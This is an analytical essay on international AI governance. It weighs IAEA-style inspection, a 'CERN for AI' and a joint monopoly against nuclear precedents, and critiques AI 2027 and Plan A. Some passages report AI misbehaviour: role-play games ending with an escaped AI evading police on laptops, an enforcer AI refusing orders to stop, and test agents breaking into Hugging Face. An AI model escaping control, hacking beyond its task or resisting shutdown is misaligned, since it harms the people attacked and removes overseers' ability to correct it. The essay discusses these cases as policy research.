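The NPT has different rules for different members. It let the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their arsenals. They promised to pursue disarmament in good faith, but the treaty set no limits or deadlines. The world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 38,000 in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986, and monitoring this growth was outside the remit of the IAEA's inspectors. The five countries let the agency inspect only civilian sites they choose to offer. The American version of the Additional Protocol also lets the government refuse access on national security grounds.

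Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that the IAEA is a poor precedent for verified limits on the leading powers. They call the NPT a great-power solution. It attracted both superpowers because it protected their lead over everyone else, and each particularly wanted to keep the bomb from countries on the other's side. A limit on AI in the United States and China would instead restrict the countries that have to enforce it.

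This difference affects all four premises of liberal institutionalism. Repeated interaction is easier to sustain when a single breach cannot decide the contest. Emery‑Xu and colleagues point out that the tenth country to acquire nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first. After North Korea withdrew, the other members could still punish and deter it. If the United States or China broke an AI agreement, the other might be unable to do either.

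Nuclear material is easier to verify than AI chips, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from decade to decade, while the number of chips that a dangerous AI needs keeps falling. Even so, the IAEA took 26 years to move from comprehensive safeguards to the Additional Protocol. An AI agency that audited only declared data centres could miss hidden ones, as the IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, so it would need the authority to search for undeclared sites from the start. The leading nuclear powers have never given the IAEA that authority over their own military programmes.

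The nuclear bargain relied heavily on issue linkage. Countries that gave up the bomb could get help with nuclear energy, and many could rely on a superpower to protect them. Sharing nuclear technology was risky, however. India, which never joined the NPT, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Leading AI countries might do better by giving others access to AI over the internet while keeping the models themselves, since they could withdraw the access later. But that offer is suited to countries that lag far behind. China has its own AI industry and nuclear weapons, so it doesn't depend on the United States for technology or protection the way most NPT members depended on a superpower.

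The NPT has been impressively durable. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and members agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, though American alliances probably deserve some of the credit along with the treaty. But the treaty requires little of its strongest members, which can keep their nuclear weapons. Most of the countries that accept deep restrictions are too weak to end the treaty by leaving, whereas the United States or China could end an AI agreement that way.

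| | IAEA and NPT | US–Soviet arms treaties | US–China deal in Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the main limits | Countries without nuclear weapons | The two strongest powers | The two strongest powers |
| Who inspects | An international agency | Each side, from outside or on site | Each side, perhaps with neutral countries |
| What each side gets in return | Civilian technology and often protection | Limits on the other side | Limits on the other side and a lower risk of disaster |
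| What happens if one party leaves | The others can continue | The treaty usually ends | The deal collapses |

Plan A closely resembles the treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles. An IAEA for AI would fit better as a second part of the system, monitoring other countries after the United States and China had agreed to limit themselves. Emery‑Xu and colleagues describe a related design they call NPT+, in which a few leading countries keep the technology and agree on rules for using it, while others go without it in return for a share of its benefits. This design requires less inspection among the leaders because it does not stop them from developing AI.

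Whether NPT+ would make AI safe depends on what happens as the technology improves. Once the superpowers could each survive a first strike and retaliate, an extra warhead added little to their security, so they could accept limits on their arsenals. AI might reach a similar plateau if researchers learned to align very capable systems and further gains in capability were small. Leading countries would then have little reason to take more risks. But if each more powerful system continued to bring a large advantage, they would go on taking risks, and keeping everyone else out would only reduce the number of countries doing so. The AI Futures Project and MIRI both fear what the leaders themselves will build, so restricting only the other countries would not address their concern.

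### Have great powers ever given up a powerful weapon?

Emery‑Xu and colleagues searched arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology without having a substitute for it. They considered three apparent exceptions but found none of them persuasive.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development of an entire class of weapons. But biological weapons could harm the side that used them, and the great powers already had nuclear weapons, which were more useful. British analysts thought biological weapons would add almost nothing to the hydrogen bomb's deterrent effect. The treaty included no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale.

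The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned countries from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. It restricted deployment, which other countries can observe and respond to more quickly than secret research, and orbital weapons offered little military advantage at the time. The ABM Treaty similarly restricted missile defences that would not have changed the balance of power at the time, and the United States withdrew once better ones seemed possible.

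This evidence should make anyone cautious about a halt to military AI, but it is weaker than it first appears. Few technologies are powerful enough to count, so the lack of precedents may just reflect the small number of cases. The idea of a substitute is also flexible, because great powers have many weapons, and after they give one up, a historian can nearly always find another that served some of the same purposes. The naval treaty of 1922 is hard to reconcile with the rule, because it made the leading navies scrap battleships, then the main measure of sea power, and stop building new ones for ten years. One can still defend the rule by pointing out that the navies kept many battleships and went on building cruisers, but a rule that can accommodate this case is hard to disprove.

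If leaders feared losing control of superintelligence, they would have much the same reason to renounce it as they had to renounce germ weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention would then be a precedent for a ban, though a worrying one, because the Soviet Union violated it. Without that fear, the historical record would count strongly against a ban.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest that countries are more willing to limit a race when they do not know who will win. As a country becomes more confident of winning, it will want weaker limits, or limits that mainly keep others out. An agency might therefore be easiest to create before anyone has a secure lead, but the danger also seems less urgent at that stage.

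### Could an agency start small and grow?

Defenders of an AI agency can reply that the IAEA did not start with its present powers either. If its founders had insisted on comprehensive inspections in 1957, there would probably have been no agency. It began with a few small reactors, trained its inspectors, and was ready to take on more when the NPT created the need. OpenAI's founders proposed a similar path, from voluntary practices by companies to national rules and then an international authority. The proposals of late 2026 could provide the early steps, such as common tests and incident reports. Keohane's theory supports this approach, because officials who already share information and know one another can reach the next agreement more easily.

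The IAEA's growth after its failure in Iraq shows that an agency can learn from its mistakes, but its strongest powers still applied mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. The best test of whether those powers could extend to nuclear-armed countries was the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA began in 1996. It was meant to let the agency check plutonium and uranium that the two countries had removed from their military programmes. Engineers developed equipment that could confirm what was in a container without revealing the design of a weapon, and lawyers drafted a model agreement. The work ended in 2002, and neither country put the system into use. Opening a data centre that trained a country's best AI to inspectors would be much harder, because the initiative covered only material that both governments had declared surplus, at a time when relations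 between them were fairly good.

Komaitis also favours starting small but thinks that a single global overseer is the wrong goal. Too few institutions can test advanced AI independently, so governments depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. He proposes a network of expert bodies, modelled on the internet, where separate organisations set technical standards and coordinate the allocation of addresses. Such a network would suit testing methods and incident reports, since countries benefit from having compatible ones. It is less suited to limits on compute, because a country that ignores a limit may get ahead, whereas a network operator that ignores the internet's standards mostly cuts itself off. Emery‑Xu and colleagues make the same distinction, arguing that professional norms can solve coordination problems but that a prisoner's dilemma calls for rewards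 and penalties.

A small AI agency would be most useful if the United States and China joined at the start, even if membership carried few obligations. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the IAEA and could later support stronger inspections from inside. Without the United States and China, an AI agency could still develop tests and train inspectors, but it would learn little about most of the world's advanced chips. Some of the tools would be ready if the two countries ever agreed on a limit, although they might prefer to inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

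## Does a CERN for AI need fewer assumptions?

In a CERN for AI, governments would build advanced AI together instead of inspecting one another's separate projects. This seems to avoid the hardest part of an AI treaty, since partners in one laboratory aren't racing each other and can watch each other work. But they would still have to worry about AI that others build elsewhere, and CERN never had a similar problem.

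### What made CERN possible

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to pool money and expertise for research on a scale that, according to Chatham House, no single country could afford. American laboratories were then attracting Europe's physicists. Members contributed roughly in proportion to their national incomes. The founding convention ruled out military work and required CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

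These terms left members with little reason to cheat. A share in a large accelerator was worth more to each member than a small accelerator of its own, and because everyone could read the results, no member fell behind by helping the others. The discoveries produced no weapons and few products to sell. A government that left lost access to the machines but endangered nobody. CERN carried on after Yugoslavia withdrew in 1961 and Spain in 1969, though Spain later rejoined. The founders were mostly allies or neutral countries, and neither superpower was a member, so CERN's success is weak evidence that rivals would share a technology they might use against each other.

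AI meets few of these conditions. Companies already pay for the most advanced research because they expect to profit from it. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford's AI Index. About 70 percent of people with new AI doctorates go into industry, up from about 20 percent two decades ago. In 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on non-defence academic AI research, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone. A joint public project would have to take over these companies or compete with them for staff.

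Members would also struggle to keep military work out of a joint AI project, because the same model can help a company's programmers and an army's hackers. A country that left could keep much of what made the project valuable, since a trained model is a file that a spy can copy, and researchers remember the methods they used. CERN's largest collider, which fills a 27-kilometre tunnel, would be harder to take home.

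### Three projects that share a name

The Simon Institute counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have been called a "CERN for AI." Darryl Wright complained in 2023 that it was often unclear whether the aim was to make AI safer or more capable. The three versions that matter most here are a public research facility, a European laboratory meant to help Europe catch up with the United States and China, and a single world project with a monopoly on the most advanced AI.

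A public facility would give scientists computing power that universities cannot afford. The computer scientist Pierre Baldi argues that shared clusters costing $10 million to $100 million are at least a hundred times too small, and that academics need something on the scale of CERN's collider. The European Union has started with much less. Its Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) is a "virtual institute" with €107 million for a pilot, according to ERA Portal Austria (2025). It links existing scientists and has no building of its own, according to Science Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. In October 2026 Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and others made initial commitments to support it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026).

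A catch-up laboratory would build leading models for Europe. In *CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations proposed spending €35 billion on one over three years, partly to make Europe less dependent on other powers. When the European Commission presented its plans for AI in science as a step towards a CERN for AI, the think tank's Max Reddel replied that the plans tried to do too many things at once. In *The RAISE trilemma*, he said that Europe could buy computing time for academics, fund risky inventions or create a true frontier laboratory.

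On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory committed to open science. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts its initial funding at more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners such as the chipmaker AMD. The founders' reasoning resembles CERN's, since they want to pursue research too long-term for investors and too demanding for universities. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

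The countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year, or about 11,400 chips running continuously. That is enough for serious research but probably not for catching up, and EFAI's initial funding is about a thirty-fifth of what the Centre for Future Generations proposed. Europe is also pursuing other projects. In July the EU invited bids for seven "gigafactories", large data centres for training AI, as reported in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The European Commission has also chosen a consortium called EUROPA to build an open model in all 24 EU languages. These efforts may be too slow. In late November an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), and EFAI will need up to six or seven of those months to open.

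Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a world monopoly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its researchers would work at a highly secure site cut off from the internet, perhaps in Singapore, and would move to more capable systems only after proving the previous ones safe. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medicines. *Taking control* (2023) combines the same institution with a worldwide cap on compute.

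The three versions depend on the premises of liberal institutionalism to very different degrees.

| | Public research facility | European catch-up laboratory | World monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeated interaction** | Useful, since members pay every year | Needed among allies who already deal with each other constantly | Essential among rivals, even when a decisive lead seems close |
| **Verifiability** | Hardly needed, since missing payments are obvious | Needed mainly to prevent theft | Essential everywhere outside the project |
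| **Issue linkage** | Optional | Useful for sharing out sites and contracts | Probably essential to compensate the leader |
| **Stickiness** | Needed to keep the money coming | Needed for long enough to catch up | Essential, since a break-up would restart the race |

A public facility and a European laboratory need fewer assumptions because neither requires the United States or China to hold back. For the same reason, neither would end a race between the two countries. A successful European laboratory would add another competitor, although it might also give Europe more influence over a later treaty.

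It would also be illegal under MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest banning training runs outside MAGIC above about 10²⁴ FLOP, the same ceiling as in MIRI's draft treaty. If EFAI's chips each performed around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they would reach that ceiling in about two and a half days.

### Why a monopoly still needs inspectors

Suppose the United States and China merged their leading AI projects. Their researchers would work in the same building, so each government could see what the other's staff were doing there, but it would still have to guess what the other government was doing elsewhere. A government could keep its best researchers at home and send the second-best, or secretly improve a copy of the joint model in a military data centre. If it pulled ahead this way, the merger would have slowed down only the partner that kept to the agreement.

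To rule this out, members would need to apply the chip checks that Baker and colleagues described for a treaty to every data centre outside the joint laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues accept this, and under their proposal governments would order cloud companies to block large training runs, verify one another's enforcement, keep a directory of advanced chips and cut off exports to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules.

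Someone would then have to stop any violation the inspectors found. *Taking control* gives part of that job to MAGIC, but a laboratory has no police or army. The large members could force a small country to comply, but if the United States or China cheated, the others would have the same choices as under a treaty: sanctions, a new race or an attack.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue that a monopoly could work with less invasive monitoring than a system of limits on national projects. Every large training run outside the monopoly would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to study each country's runs to decide which were acceptable. This would be an advantage over Plan A, where companies continue to train advanced models and regulators must judge what they do. But the advantage comes from banning everyone else's large runs, which governments could do without merging their projects. MIRI's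 halt, for example, has an equally simple rule and no joint laboratory.

Unlike a halt, a joint project can continue research and produce benefits to share, which gives countries a reason to join. It might also deter cheating by staying far ahead of any secret project. With the same methods, a secret project with 1 percent of the compute would need 100 years to repeat one year of the joint project's training. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think such a lead could make a monopoly largely self-enforcing if AI continues to favour whoever has the most resources.

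Theft would remove that protection, because a spy who copied the finished model would save the secret project the whole century. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that determined governments can keep secrets, citing the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The example is awkward because Soviet spies obtained information about the bomb from Los Alamos and used it in their own programme, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues also acknowledge that admitting more countries makes the project harder to secure. But if most members never see the research, they have to trust the few that do.

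The leading country would need a reason to give up its lead. Suppose winning is worth 100, disaster is worth nothing, and the leader has a 60 percent chance of winning if there is no disaster. A merged project would have a 5 percent chance of disaster and would divide the gains equally, so each side could expect 47.5 from it. The leader would prefer to merge only if it thought a race carried more than about a 21 percent chance of disaster. If its chance of winning were 80 percent, that threshold would rise to about 41 percent. If the partners instead divided the gains according to their chances of winning, 60–40 in the first example, both would prefer to merge whenever the race was more dangerous than the joint project.

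That division would be hard to guarantee, because control of a superintelligence is hard to divide. Emery‑Xu and colleagues warn that one state or group of states might capture the institution and exclude the rest. They discuss one safeguard that would require a digital key from each major power to start any training run, and a cruder one that would place the project at a site any of those powers could destroy. Both would protect the partners from a takeover, but would also allow one government to stop the project during an unrelated quarrel.

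### The Baruch Plan

Governments considered international ownership of a dangerous technology in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. In March, an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspection alone offered no prospect of security. It expected inspectors to argue endlessly about which activities were peaceful if countries kept their own nuclear plants. The committee therefore wanted an international authority to control uranium and thorium, starting with the mines. Anyone else who mined uranium without permission would break the rules, whatever their purpose. The argument for MAGIC applies the same reasoning to chips.

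Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added penalties for violations such as owning atomic bombs illegally, and proposed that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had deliberately avoided both subjects, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Under his plan, the United States would eventually hand over its bombs and its nuclear secrets.

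The order of the steps became a central point of dispute. The authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, so foreign officials would enter the Soviet Union long before the United States gave up its weapons. According to an account published by the IAEA, the transition could have taken years. During that time the Soviet Union would have revealed its mines and nuclear sites to a rival that could still bomb them.

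Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse order five days after Baruch's speech. His draft convention would have banned atomic weapons and required countries to destroy them within three months, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). The Soviet Union was building a bomb, and the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check. American officials also saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe while their own army was shrinking, so they would not give up the bomb without controls. They never considered concessions on the authority or the staged timetable, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

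The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none on 30 December. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and no authority came into being. The United States and the Soviet Union had both continued their weapons programmes during the talks, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American plant that was enriching uranium at the time. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

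The Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan's order of steps was reasonable, but a better timetable might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* suggests that Moscow offered a coherent alternative partly to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly. By 1948 the Soviet Union was willing to let the ban on atomic weapons and the controls begin together, and the two sides still could not agree.

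A world AI project would face the same question of who goes first. American companies could hand over their best models before Chinese data centres were fully open to inspection, or China could open the data centres first. The two governments could exchange chips in small, equal batches, as they do in *AI 2027*, but they could not take back a model or a training method after sharing it. Both countries already have advanced AI, which makes their position easier than in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. But it is also harder because private companies own most of the leading models, whereas Baruch was offering weapons that his government already possessed.

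### Is the idea a distraction?

One campaigner for binding limits on AI argued in 2026 that a CERN for AI distracts governments from creating an inspectorate. Governments are likely to fund a new laboratory, which would remain two or three generations behind the leading companies unless those companies paused. A CERN for AI would greatly improve safety if it combined a pause with a merger of the companies, but their chief executives would probably refuse. The campaigner thinks that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research, and that governments should therefore agree on red lines for AI first and then create an agency like the IAEA to check compliance.

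Supporters of a CERN for AI expect collaboration to improve AI development. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage compares AI development to a world where one person constructs each building, without enough time or expertise, because the law or mutual distrust prevents people from forming teams. He argues that many countries and companies could do the work better by pooling their resources in one civilian project, though he is not sure this is the right overall plan. In *Building CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations makes the case for Europe, arguing that talented researchers with excellent equipment and the freedom to choose their methods could develop AI that people can trust.

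The campaigner would support a pause and a merged project together if governments seriously offered them, so the disagreement with Brundage is mainly about what is achievable. The criticism of European laboratories is stronger, at least as a judgement of their stated purpose. The Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* lists competitiveness, sovereignty and security as the aims of its frontier AI initiative, and EFAI's founders emphasise talent and new companies. A laboratory can still contribute to safety without matching the largest models. With 11,400 chips, researchers could test many ways to make AI more reliable. Open publication would let companies elsewhere adopt the results, but nothing would oblige them to do so if the safer methods were slower or more expensive.

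A CERN for AI may also be unable to publish as openly as CERN does. The Centre for Future Generations wants Europe's frontier initiative to handle security-sensitive and dual-use research in-house, whereas CERN's founders avoided such research by excluding military work. The more a joint laboratory discovers that could help an attacker, the more it will have to keep from the public, and perhaps from some of its own members.

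An inspectorate would be useful with or without a merger. A world monopoly would need inspectors from its first day, and governments could start inspecting data centres without agreeing on who should own the AI inside them.

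## Do the scenarios argue for their premises or stipulate them?

Governments could start inspecting data centres before they agreed on who should own the AI inside, but they would first have to want inspectors there. Anyone who writes a treaty or agency branch has to get governments to want inspections, then keep the four premises of liberal institutionalism true for as long as the agreement is needed.

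Suppose a scenario needs inspectors to find a rival's hidden chips. Its writers can argue that the inspectors would succeed, by estimating how many chips a government could hide and explaining how inspectors would find the rest. They can plan for failure, by choosing treaty terms under which the missing chips do little harm. They can leave the question open, by listing the search as an unsolved problem. Or they can stipulate success, by writing that the inspectors find the chips without supporting the claim.

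The table shows how the writers of four works treat the premises. The entries for *AI 2027* refer to its slowdown ending.

| | Repeated interaction | Verifiability | Issue linkage | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Designed around | Designed around | Stipulated | Designed around |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Designed around | Argued | Left open | Designed around |
| MIRI's research agenda | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |
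| RAND's "The Corked Bottle" | Stipulated | Stipulated | Stipulated | Stipulated |

Writers can stipulate a true premise or argue badly for a false one. Designs also depend on premises. Plan A's threat to destroy a cheater's data centres works only if a government would carry it out, and the enforcer in *AI 2027* works only if both countries can build an AI they are right to trust.

### How the writers treat each premise

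None of the four works argues that a race for advanced AI will repeat by itself. The AI Futures Project thinks a lead of a few months might settle the race for good, so it could hardly make that argument. Its scenarios create the repetition instead. In *AI 2027*, the two countries replace their chips in equal stages until a shared AI can enforce the treaty. In Plan A, each side can destroy the other's new data centres. MIRI's agenda includes the question of how governments could use chip controls to sustain a long moratorium, a question that covers why states would keep complying and how long the arrangement could last.

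Verifiability gets by far the most argument, nearly all of it in Plan A. Kokotajlo said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the team imagined a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric power station and worked out how much power it would need, how smuggled chips would reach it and how fast its AI would improve. *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), a post the project published the day after the scenario, estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate equals about 1.5 million H100 chips, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them. The post says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain.

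Kokotajlo responds to readers who think such a project would make any treaty hopeless. He argues that if a tiny share of the world's chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the leading companies, which have far more, could get there in a few months. Anyone who fears the secret project should fear the open race even more. This is a good reason to want a treaty, but it doesn't make one easier to enforce.

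Friedman points to a gap between the argument and the plot. The AI Futures Project concedes in its own assessment that many essential verification systems don't exist yet, and that core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Kokotajlo denies that Plan A needs the new technology to begin. He says inspectors could visit every data centre today and check by hand that the chips were cold and switched off. The chips would earn nothing until monitored data centres were built, which he thinks would take 6 to 18 months under a crash programme. He expects the initial equipment to cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring to add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

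Checking chips by hand would work for the data centres that governments declare, but inspectors would still have to find the others. Smuggling makes this harder. If Chinese buyers have smuggled in chips that the Chinese government cannot locate, the government can't prove that it isn't hiding them. Kokotajlo thinks this could prevent a deal that both governments wanted.

Issue linkage gets the least attention. In *AI 2027*, the public treaty gives both countries nearly everything they want because two superintelligent AIs draft it that way. Plan A offers China benefits in AI, but Kokotajlo says the team has no strong opinion about the "horse trading", meaning the concessions, rewards and threats that would get both sides to sign. He invites anyone who finds the terms too generous to propose tougher ones. That leaves open whether any terms would satisfy both governments, which Friedman considers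 the central question. Friedman also objects to the plan's claim that getting the rest of the world to take part would be "surprisingly easy", since Taiwan, the Netherlands and others would have their own demands.

Plan A is more careful than most treaty proposals about whether its deal will last. It assumes the deal may well collapse and aims to get the needed benefits from it within about a decade. In *AI 2027*, the treaty lasts because the AI that enforces it will not accept orders to stop.

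Short scenarios have little room to argue for their premises. In "The Corked Bottle", a malfunction leads to a worldwide halt, but the scenario leaves unexplained who inspects, what each country gets and why they all keep complying. That is enough for an exercise in which officials ask what they would do during a halt, but it gives them no reason to expect one. CFG still developed its short scenarios carefully, building the set in several steps and refining it in structured sessions with independent experts. The table omits "A Bright Winter", CFG's most hopeful slow path, because technical limits slow AI in that scenario and no agreement has to hold.

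### Will leaders want a deal?

The four premises matter only if both governments prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Keohane's theory explains how states with that preference can reach and keep an agreement, but not where the preference comes from, so a scenario has to account for it in some other way.

*AI 2027* forecasts that human leaders will not want a deal enough to make one. MIRI's agenda leaves open how to create the political will for a halt. Plan A assumes American political will "by narrative fiat," as Alexander puts it in *Introducing Plan A*, but tries to explain China's. He says China's consent is one of the points the team worked hardest to justify.

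Even so, Kokotajlo thinks that Chinese leaders would probably refuse at present, because they don't take the danger of losing control of AI very seriously and believe that time is on their side. A frightening incident might make them take the danger more seriously. They might also stop believing that time is on their side if they concluded that America's advantage in compute would keep it ahead until superintelligence arrived. When his interviewer asked which government was less likely to end up wanting a deal, Kokotajlo had no strong opinion but leaned towards the American one, because a country in the lead finds it easier to think that all is well. Plan A argues for Chinese consent but stipulates American consent, which would be the harder to get if he is right.

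Kokotajlo gives reasons why Americans should want a deal, and some don't depend on fear of misaligned AI. A national security official who wants America to beat China because America is a democracy should also worry that whoever controls superintelligence could end that democracy. A president and the head of an AI company might struggle for control, and either could lose. Other countries might start a war to avoid being left powerless. Kokotajlo accepts that his argument is weakest for presidents and chief executives, who might hope to win such a struggle, but they are the people who would have to agree to slow down. His reasons show that nearly everyone else should pressure them, and the scenario relies on the 2028 election to turn that pressure into policy.

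Kokotajlo doesn't trust predictions about what the public will care about. For years, he says, nearly everyone expected people to worry about jobs and pay little attention to superintelligence, but many Americans now take an AI takeover seriously, and some of the loudest complaints have been about the water that data centres use. He therefore works out what would be in people's interest and depicts them talking about that. This is a reasonable way to write a story without better evidence, but it assumes that voters and politicians will recognise their interests in time, which is much of what the scenario needs to show. Friedman, who makes this objection about Chinese leaders, calls this assumption an "awakening" theory of politics.

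A reader made a related criticism in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement. The reader argued that Plan A requires politicians to believe both that superintelligence is coming and that every decision about AI is a decision about China. Most politicians regard these as separate subjects. If voters were angry with AI companies in 2028, a candidate could promise to nationalise them, which is much easier to explain than a treaty with inspectors. The reader noted that this option is not one of the scenario's five plans. The comment points to a problem with the phrase "political will", because a public that wants government action on AI may not want an agreement with a rival, and the anger that a treaty needs could just as easily support a different policy.

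Governments also need to be able to carry out their decisions. According to Friedman, China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure quickly but bad at openness and independent auditing, and the United States is roughly the reverse. He complains that Plan A gives both countries the strengths of both systems. *Additional research for Plan A* concedes some of this, describing American governance as a part of the scenario that the team is especially uncertain about and that is further outside its expertise.

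American leaders would also have to stay willing to keep the deal for a decade after signing it. Alexander raises this problem and, a little mockingly, calls the team's answer an "excuse". In that answer, trustworthy AI forecasters in the 2030s advise voters, journalists and politicians on which policies will work, which reinvigorates the political system. The AI Futures Project published a supplement on such tools, so it has not simply stipulated them. But they become available only after the deal has begun, so they can't help persuade the president who proposes it.

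The political will for a deal may also come too late. Under *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the plan's authors wrote that a deal becomes more feasible as AI's effects grow, because governments become readier to do unprecedented things. He warned that by then there might be no time left, and that secret projects would be much more dangerous if the deal began when AI research was already largely automated. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. The deal is meant to come before full automation, but the president in Plan A proposes it in 2029, so by this forecast there is about an even chance that the proposal would come afterward.

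### Do incidents produce agreements?

Many treaty branches rely on a frightening event to change leaders' minds. The AI Futures Project's role-playing exercises provide some evidence about this. Kokotajlo reports that the players representing the United States and China have often agreed to shut AI down, though not in most games. They usually did so after an AI had escaped, and by then it was usually too late.

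Three or four games ended in much the same position. An AI was loose on the internet, moving between collections of laptops to avoid the police. Its escape had frightened governments into agreeing to an international shutdown, but one or both of the great powers were cheating by running a secret project on smuggled chips.

The exercises show what the players thought leaders would do, and many people who join such games already take the danger seriously. The Plan A games don't help answer this question because they begin with both governments already interested in a deal.

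Two episodes in 2026 provide better evidence, because real governments had to respond. The first concerned Anthropic's Mythos model. According to Kokotajlo, the Trump administration had opposed all AI regulation and considered licensing a terrible idea from the previous administration. It then abruptly ordered export controls on Anthropic's Claude and stopped its deployment, out of concern that users could get around its safeguards. He takes this as encouraging evidence that a government can reverse itself quickly, and it does support that conclusion. But the order restricted one American company's product and kept it from foreigners, which didn't require Washington to trust or bargain with anyone. The episode is therefore weak evidence of its willingness to make a deal with Beijing.

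In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Kokotajlo called it a more egregious case of misalignment than he had expected by this date, and nothing as serious happens in the 2026 chapters of *AI 2027*. If incidents reliably create the will for a treaty, this one should have created some.

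Governments did respond, but the United States and China, the two that would have to accept a limit, agreed only on a channel for warning each other. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

The responses suggest that an incident reinforces whatever a government already wanted to do. Countries with little compute asked for international oversight, a state government used its courts, and the White House still preferred voluntary rules at home and chip controls on China. Some of this, particularly the chip controls, would probably have happened without the break-in.

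On the Lawfare podcast in early August, Kokotajlo said that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition in the weeks since *AI 2040* came out. They wanted the government to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this with other governments. OpenAI and Anthropic went further than the White House by broadly endorsing the petition and calling the idea reasonable. Their support matters for a treaty because companies that expect a slowdown to hurt them could lobby against one.

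An incident can change minds only if people hear about it. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, complains that OpenAI disclosed what had happened only when outsiders forced it to, and that the public might never have learned of the break-in if Hugging Face had kept quiet. The events badly shook the post's writer, who thought that society was still mostly not waking up. A treaty branch that begins with a warning therefore also needs someone willing to publicise it, like the whistleblower in *AI 2027*.

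Defenders of the incident theory can reply that the break-in killed nobody and that a worse event would have a stronger effect. They may be right, since the test-ban treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis, which was far more frightening than a hacked company. But if they explain every weak response by saying the incident was too small, no evidence could count against the theory. They could make it testable by predicting, for example, that if an AI caused deaths in both countries, the two governments would begin talks on limits to compute within six months.

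The Lawfare interviewer reported that after the Hugging Face break-in Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and lowered his estimate for Plan D, the unrestrained race, from 30 to 20 percent. Plan A gained only three of the ten points that Plan D lost. Its odds rose by a factor of 1.24, from about 0.18 to 1 to about 0.22 to 1. If every further incident raised the odds by the same factor, Plan A would reach 50 percent after seven more. The effect might grow as incidents became more serious, but it could also shrink as people got used to them.

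### Can a stress test assume its hardest step?

Friedman's most serious criticism concerns scenario scrutiny, the AI Futures Project's method of testing policies by writing them out as stories. He argues that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't "simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". Doing so leaves out the hardest part of the test, so the scenario can't show whether the policy would work.

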